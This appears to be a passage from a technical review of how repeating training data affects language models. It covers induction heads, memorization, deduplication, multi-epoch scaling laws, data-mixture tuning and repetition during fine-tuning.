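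Their explanation starts from an untrained model, which attends about equally to every token. The one useful token has little influence on the prediction, so training gives the model only a faint signal to attend to it. Showing that token several times in a prompt strengthens the signal. Repeating the same few tokens across examples works less directly. The model quickly learns to handle those tokens, which strengthens the signal to attend to the right place and so helps it learn the rest.

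Repeating tokens across examples helps only temporarily, because in the long run a model learns more slowly from less varied data. Too much repetition also led to overfitting. If the question token appears several times in every prompt, a model can score well by picking the most frequent partner token, but this strategy fails when nothing repeats. With heavy repetition, test accuracy began to rise late in training, much as test loss recovered late in the most extreme Anthropic runs.

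Both sets of results can be true because they concern different kinds of repetition and different stages of training. Repeating a phrase within one prompt encourages a model to look back at earlier text, whereas repeating documents across a training run, as Hernandez and colleagues did, encourages it to memorize them. Hernandez and colleagues also tested their models after 100 billion tokens, while Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning appears abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Repetition could have made the induction heads form sooner and still left them weaker by the end of training.

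Even within a prompt, repeated phrases are only part of what helps induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces these heads back to the training examples that most influenced them. Adding more of those examples affected the heads more than adding control text with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases.

### How to test for competition directly

Hernandez and colleagues proposed measuring how many parameters a model devotes to memorization at different repeat counts, to see whether this leaves fewer for induction heads. This is hard to measure because memorized text and general skills can share the same neurons. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model on 100 short stories repeated 128 times each, then tried to delete the stories by removing the neurons that seemed to store them. This harmed the model's general performance more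 than deleting memorized strings of random tokens did.

They then designed a training method that controls where memorization happens. In their small-scale version, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer are active for all text. The rest form a pool, and each document activates its own fixed selection from the pool every time it appears. Other documents seldom disturb those neurons, so memorized text builds up there, and the researchers can switch off the whole pool after training. In models of 360M and 1.7B parameters, switching it off closed more than half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories. Loss on new text stayed about as low as with standard training.

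Repeating the stories improved the models' performance on new ones, so the experiment did not test whether memorization competes with other learning for capacity. Ghosal and colleagues also did not measure copying or induction heads. But researchers could apply the method to the Anthropic setup at the most harmful repeat count. If memorization takes capacity from induction heads, giving it separate neurons should restore the prefix matching score, and copying should recover too. The test would need a control in which each repeated document activates a different set of neurons each time it appears, to check that any recovery does not come merely from switching neurons on and off.

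A negative result would be harder to interpret. The reserved neurons are in the feed-forward layers, while induction heads are in the attention layers, so memorization could still be competing with copying there. A model made only of attention layers has almost nowhere else to store memorized text. This may be why those models did so badly on the passage about the Potters and the Dursleys, and it is a reason not to assume that larger, standard transformers lose as much of their copying ability.

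## What the findings mean for choosing and repeating training data

Hernandez and colleagues' main advice is that developers of models as large as GPT-3 should take care not to overfit the sources they repeat for quality, such as Wikipedia and books. They also proposed that developers treat a training loss close to zero on the repeated text as a warning sign, since it coincided with the worst damage in their runs.

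This check takes little compute because it needs no control models, but it can mislead in both directions. A model's loss on a tiny pool of text is also near zero after it has seen the pool many thousands of times, and by then most of the damage is gone. Conversely, a damaged model's loss on repeated text can look normal. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* describes models that saw each portion of their data several times in a row instead of once per epoch. Their loss on new text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte (a unit of loss that does not depend on how text is split into tokens), yet they predicted old and new text almost equally well. The check is little help with accidental copies because the developer does not know which text to watch.

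The warning about Wikipedia also goes beyond what the experiment tested, since it repeated a random sample and measured only loss. The team noted that overfitting does not always make a model worse at practical tasks. They did not try early stopping, weight decay or other ways to limit overfitting. Later experiments fill some of these gaps, but their results depend heavily on what gets repeated and what the model is for.

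### Whether fine-tuning repairs the damage

Developers often pre-train a model on a broad collection of data and then fine-tune it on something narrower. To test whether fine-tuning would undo the harm from repeated data, Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned damaged text models on Python code. The damaged model ended up worse at Python than a model trained on Python from scratch. The difference was equivalent to a 1.6-fold reduction in model size. The model also soon forgot the repeated text, so memorizing it brought no lasting benefit.

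The paper is inconsistent about which model was fine-tuned. The results section describes an 800M model with a 50% repeated share, whose effective size on ordinary text had fallen 10-fold. The caption of the fine-tuning figure and the discussion both give a 90% share, and the discussion puts the reduction in effective size at 73-fold. The 90% share is more likely, because the discussion also says that only repetition this extreme produced a large effect. With either share, the result is weak evidence about the 10% share used in the main experiment.

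The fall from 73-fold to 1.6-fold also overstates the recovery, because the two numbers have different baselines. The first compares the damaged model with models pre-trained on unrepeated text, and the second compares it with a model that had no pre-training. The remaining gap with a normally pre-trained model was probably larger than 1.6-fold. But according to the figure's caption, the damaged model caught up with the normal one after trailing it for several billion tokens, so it is hard to say how much harm would last through longer fine-tuning.

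### Accidental copies

Katherine Lee and colleagues made the case for deduplication in 2021, before the Anthropic paper, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. Hernandez and colleagues cite that work as evidence that copies greatly impair performance on practical tasks. But according to Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Lee's team found an improvement in perplexity, a measure derived from test loss, and did not test practical tasks.

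Muennighoff and colleagues tested deduplication and found no benefit. They removed every sample with a 100-character overlap from a web collection, trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on the rest, and averaged their scores on 19 language tasks. This left only 21 billion tokens for a run of 84 billion, so the models saw the cleaned text four times. The test therefore compared accidental copies with deliberate repetition, a choice that a developer with plenty of text would not face. They also found that filtering worked better on a noisier collection, and noted that deduplication may still reduce memorization, which their tasks did not measure.

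Deduplication software usually looks for matching strings of text. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) that this misses a kind of copy that matters more as models improve. They took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each text they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients for a page and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English pages. In stronger models they were consistently more alike, so a translation taught the model some of the same things again.

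They summarize the effect in a formula for how many independent documents a collection is really worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, $K$ is the number of distinct meanings they express (assumed equally common), and $\rho$ is how similar the gradients are for two documents with the same meaning, from 0 to 1. If 100 million documents express a million meanings and $\rho$ is 0.1, they are worth about 9 million independent documents. If a stronger model raises $\rho$ to 0.5, they are worth only about 2 million. Larger collections also contain more near-matches. Kazdan and colleagues compared samples of up to 100 million pages and found that the similarity between each page and its closest neighbor rose slowly at first, then much faster in the largest samples. In a collection of synthetic text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that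 size.

The evidence that this harms training is weaker. Models large enough to recognize translations were too expensive to train, so the team used exact copies as a worst-case substitute, in models of 34M to 344M parameters. Loss rose much more for the larger models. But the team also trained larger models on proportionally more tokens, so with the same pool of documents, the largest model saw each document about ten times as often as the smallest did. That difference alone could explain much of the trend.

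In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write that the findings of Hernandez's and Lee's teams motivated aggressive deduplication, but cite no developer who gives that reason. The Anthropic experiment supports the practice only indirectly, because Hernandez and colleagues left repeated sentences, repeated paragraphs and near-copies for later work, and these make up much of the accidental repetition on the web.

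### Repeating a whole corpus

A developer who runs out of text can train on all of it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on more than 400 models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Their 8.7B model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than when the same model was trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, that increase is equivalent to having about 6% fewer parameters, whereas the 800M model in the Anthropic experiment performed like a model about half its size.

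To estimate the value of further epochs, they replaced the number of training tokens in the usual scaling law with an effective number:

$$D' = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/15.4}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of epochs. Four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text and 16 epochs about 10.6. No number of epochs is worth more than 16.4.

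These results do not contradict the 2022 paper, because four is a small repeat count. The power law that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to the lower edge of the harmful range gives about 11 repeats for a model of 8.7 billion parameters. Another difference is that repeating everything equally gives no passage extra weight. In the linear regression that Chudnovsky and colleagues used to explain the damage, the excess error came from copied examples outweighing the others. If every example appears $r$ times, the unrepeated part $C_u$ disappears, $A$ becomes $rC_d$, and the repeat count cancels:

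$$A^{-1}(r^2C_d)A^{-1} = C_d^{-1}$$

The regression learns exactly what it would have learned from one copy of each example. A language model, however, improves with a second epoch and can overfit after many.

The measure $z$ from *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* estimates the harm from repetition and applies to both cases. It rises with extra epochs and falls with distinct text per parameter. Four epochs at a compute-optimal budget give a $z$ of about 0.6, while the Anthropic team's pool of 100 million tokens, shown 100 times to the 800M model, gives about 790. The damage does not grow in proportion to $z$, because repeating only part of the data does less harm than $z$ suggests. The measure also cannot explain why the damage falls again after the peak, because $z$ keeps rising with the repeat count.

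Muennighoff and colleagues looked for double descent and found it. On a corpus of 100 million tokens, loss rose at 200 epochs in all the models they plotted, then fell again with more epochs. They left most of these runs out of their fits because their formula assumes that more epochs never make a model worse, an assumption that also makes the formula a poor guide to heavy repetition.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, allow for this by counting repeated tokens as useful and then adding a penalty for overfitting:

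$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P(R-1)\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are the standard scaling law, with constants fitted to runs of one epoch, and the last is $z$ multiplied by a constant $P$. A more detailed version fits better and adds a larger penalty for each extra epoch than for the one before. The team used it to recommend larger models and fewer epochs. With 500 million distinct tokens and the same compute, their recommended 2.2B model, trained for 3 epochs, reached a perplexity of 17.7, while a 950M model trained for 7 epochs, based on the earlier formula, reached 19.3.

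Lovelace and colleagues also tested weight decay, one of the remedies that the 2022 paper left out. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages it from fitting individual examples too closely. Raising it tenfold from the usual setting cut $P$ by about 70%. A similar change might reduce the damage that Hernandez and colleagues measured, but Lovelace and colleagues repeated whole corpora for at most 16 epochs, which is very different from repeating a small pool of data 100 times.

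Repeating data for even four epochs can reduce its value. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. But at the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, it took about ten. The models were trained without weight decay, which may partly explain why these estimates are less favorable than the earlier ones. The same number of epochs did more harm with code than with prose.

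### Repeating selected sources

When developers repeat a chosen source such as Wikipedia, they usually set its share of the training data by trying several mixtures in short runs and extrapolating. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) found in *Repetition Mismatch* that this extrapolation can be badly wrong because a source repeats less often in a short run than in a long one.

"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" describes an experiment that mixed web text with 117 million tokens of Wikipedia's best articles to find the share of Wikipedia that gave the lowest loss on other Wikipedia articles. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia, which meant about five passes through the articles. A trial one-sixteenth as long pointed to 100% Wikipedia, which was reasonable for the trial because it meant only two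 passes, but in the full run it would have meant 32.

Their remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. If the full run has $T$ tokens, of which a share $h$ comes from a source of $n$ tokens, the source repeats $Th/n$ times. A trial with one-sixteenth of the tokens and one-sixteenth of the source keeps that number the same:

$$\frac{(T/16)\,h}{n/16} = \frac{Th}{n}$$

With this change, the short trial came within 10 percentage points of the best share, while the ordinary trial had missed by 85. Abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed gave similar results. The method failed for the smallest model, with 30M parameters, because a sixteenth of the articles gave it too little distinct text to learn from. In the full run, that model did best with about 24 repeats.

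The best repeat counts that Zhou and colleagues found fell with model size, just as the harmful range did in 2022, but they were much lower. That range starts at about 35 repeats for a 1.17B model and 270 for a 30M model, according to Anthropic's fit. A developer who tunes the mixture properly would therefore stop long before reaching it. The greater risk comes from copying a mixture from a short trial, or from using a source that already has many copies elsewhere in the collection. However, Zhou and colleagues scored their models only on text like the source they repeated, which favors repetition, so a general-purpose model might do best with even fewer repeats.

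The best number of passes can be far higher for a specific skill. Zuo and colleagues trained a 100M model on 800 million tokens of mathematics mixed with web text, always in the same order, and tested it on mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at about 30 passes with 50 million tokens of web text in each cycle, and at about 175 with 800 million. They attribute the later peak to spacing, because a longer cycle gives the model more time to forget each problem before it returns. The longer cycle also contained more varied text, which helped separately from spacing, as even a small amount of web text gave much better results than none.

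The spacing between repeats might also explain some of the Anthropic results. In the 2022 fit, the harmful range for a 100M model is about 140 to 5,100 repeats. Over 100 billion tokens, each passage would return every 20 to 700 million tokens. In a separate run, a model of the same size largely forgot a passage within 1 to 5 billion tokens, so a passage in the harmful range would return before the model had forgotten it. But spacing cannot be the whole explanation, because when Chudnovsky and colleagues made their runs 16 times longer, the gap between repeats also became 16 times longer, and the most harmful number of repeats hardly changed.

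Developers repeat selected sources, though usually far fewer than 100 times. According to Zuo and colleagues, the developers of the open model OLMo 3 capped repetition at 4 to 7 passes, and Microsoft's Phi-4 team reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic data. The team behind SmolLM2, another small model, saw progress level off early when they repeated mathematics data about ten times.

### Narrow tasks and fine-tuning

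The sharpest contrast with the 2022 result comes from an experiment with almost the same design. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained 35M-parameter transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A quarter of the training examples came from a random pool of 50,000, each seen about 3,000 times, and the rest were new. This much repetition is well inside the range that the 2022 paper found harmful for language models of that size. Yet these models learned to recognize 67 of the 100 smallest divisors on average, compared with 25 for models that saw only new examples.

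Repetition helped even more with multiplication modulo 67, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a product by 67. None of the 30 models trained only on new examples learned the task. When a quarter of training came from 2.5 million examples repeated 60 times each, 58% of models reached 99% accuracy. Choosing the repeated examples carefully brought little or no further gain.

One likely reason for the difference is that these tasks have exact rules, which a model tends to learn suddenly after a long period without progress. Repetition may help the model learn them, much as repetition made attention patterns form sooner in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues. Ordinary text has no single rule, and a language model that sees only new text improves steadily. Charton and Kempe suggest that their method might help with fine-tuning language models, but they did not test this.

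Repetition can help in fine-tuning, as Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, either once on 51,200 long worked solutions to reasoning problems or for 128 epochs on 400. Both runs had the same number of training steps. The model trained on 400 solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on tests of mathematics and science, even though its loss on unseen solutions was higher. Hernandez and colleagues had listed this kind of gap between loss and task performance as a limitation.

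Much of the gain in accuracy came from the models learning to finish their answers. After one epoch, they completed only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, and after 32 epochs they completed about 89%. Average accuracy rose by less, from 17% to 39%, so the share of completed answers that were correct fell from roughly 70% to 44%. This drop does not mean that reasoning got worse, because the answers completed after one epoch were probably to easier problems. The models learned about as well from solutions with wrong final answers, which suggests that repetition mostly taught them how to set out and conclude an argument, using abilities they already had from pre-training.

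Memorization of training data was a warning sign in the 2022 paper, but here it is almost the opposite. Test scores kept rising until the models could predict nearly every token of their training solutions, and Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping at that point. Training further can lower scores. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after 8 epochs and fell to 12% after 128.
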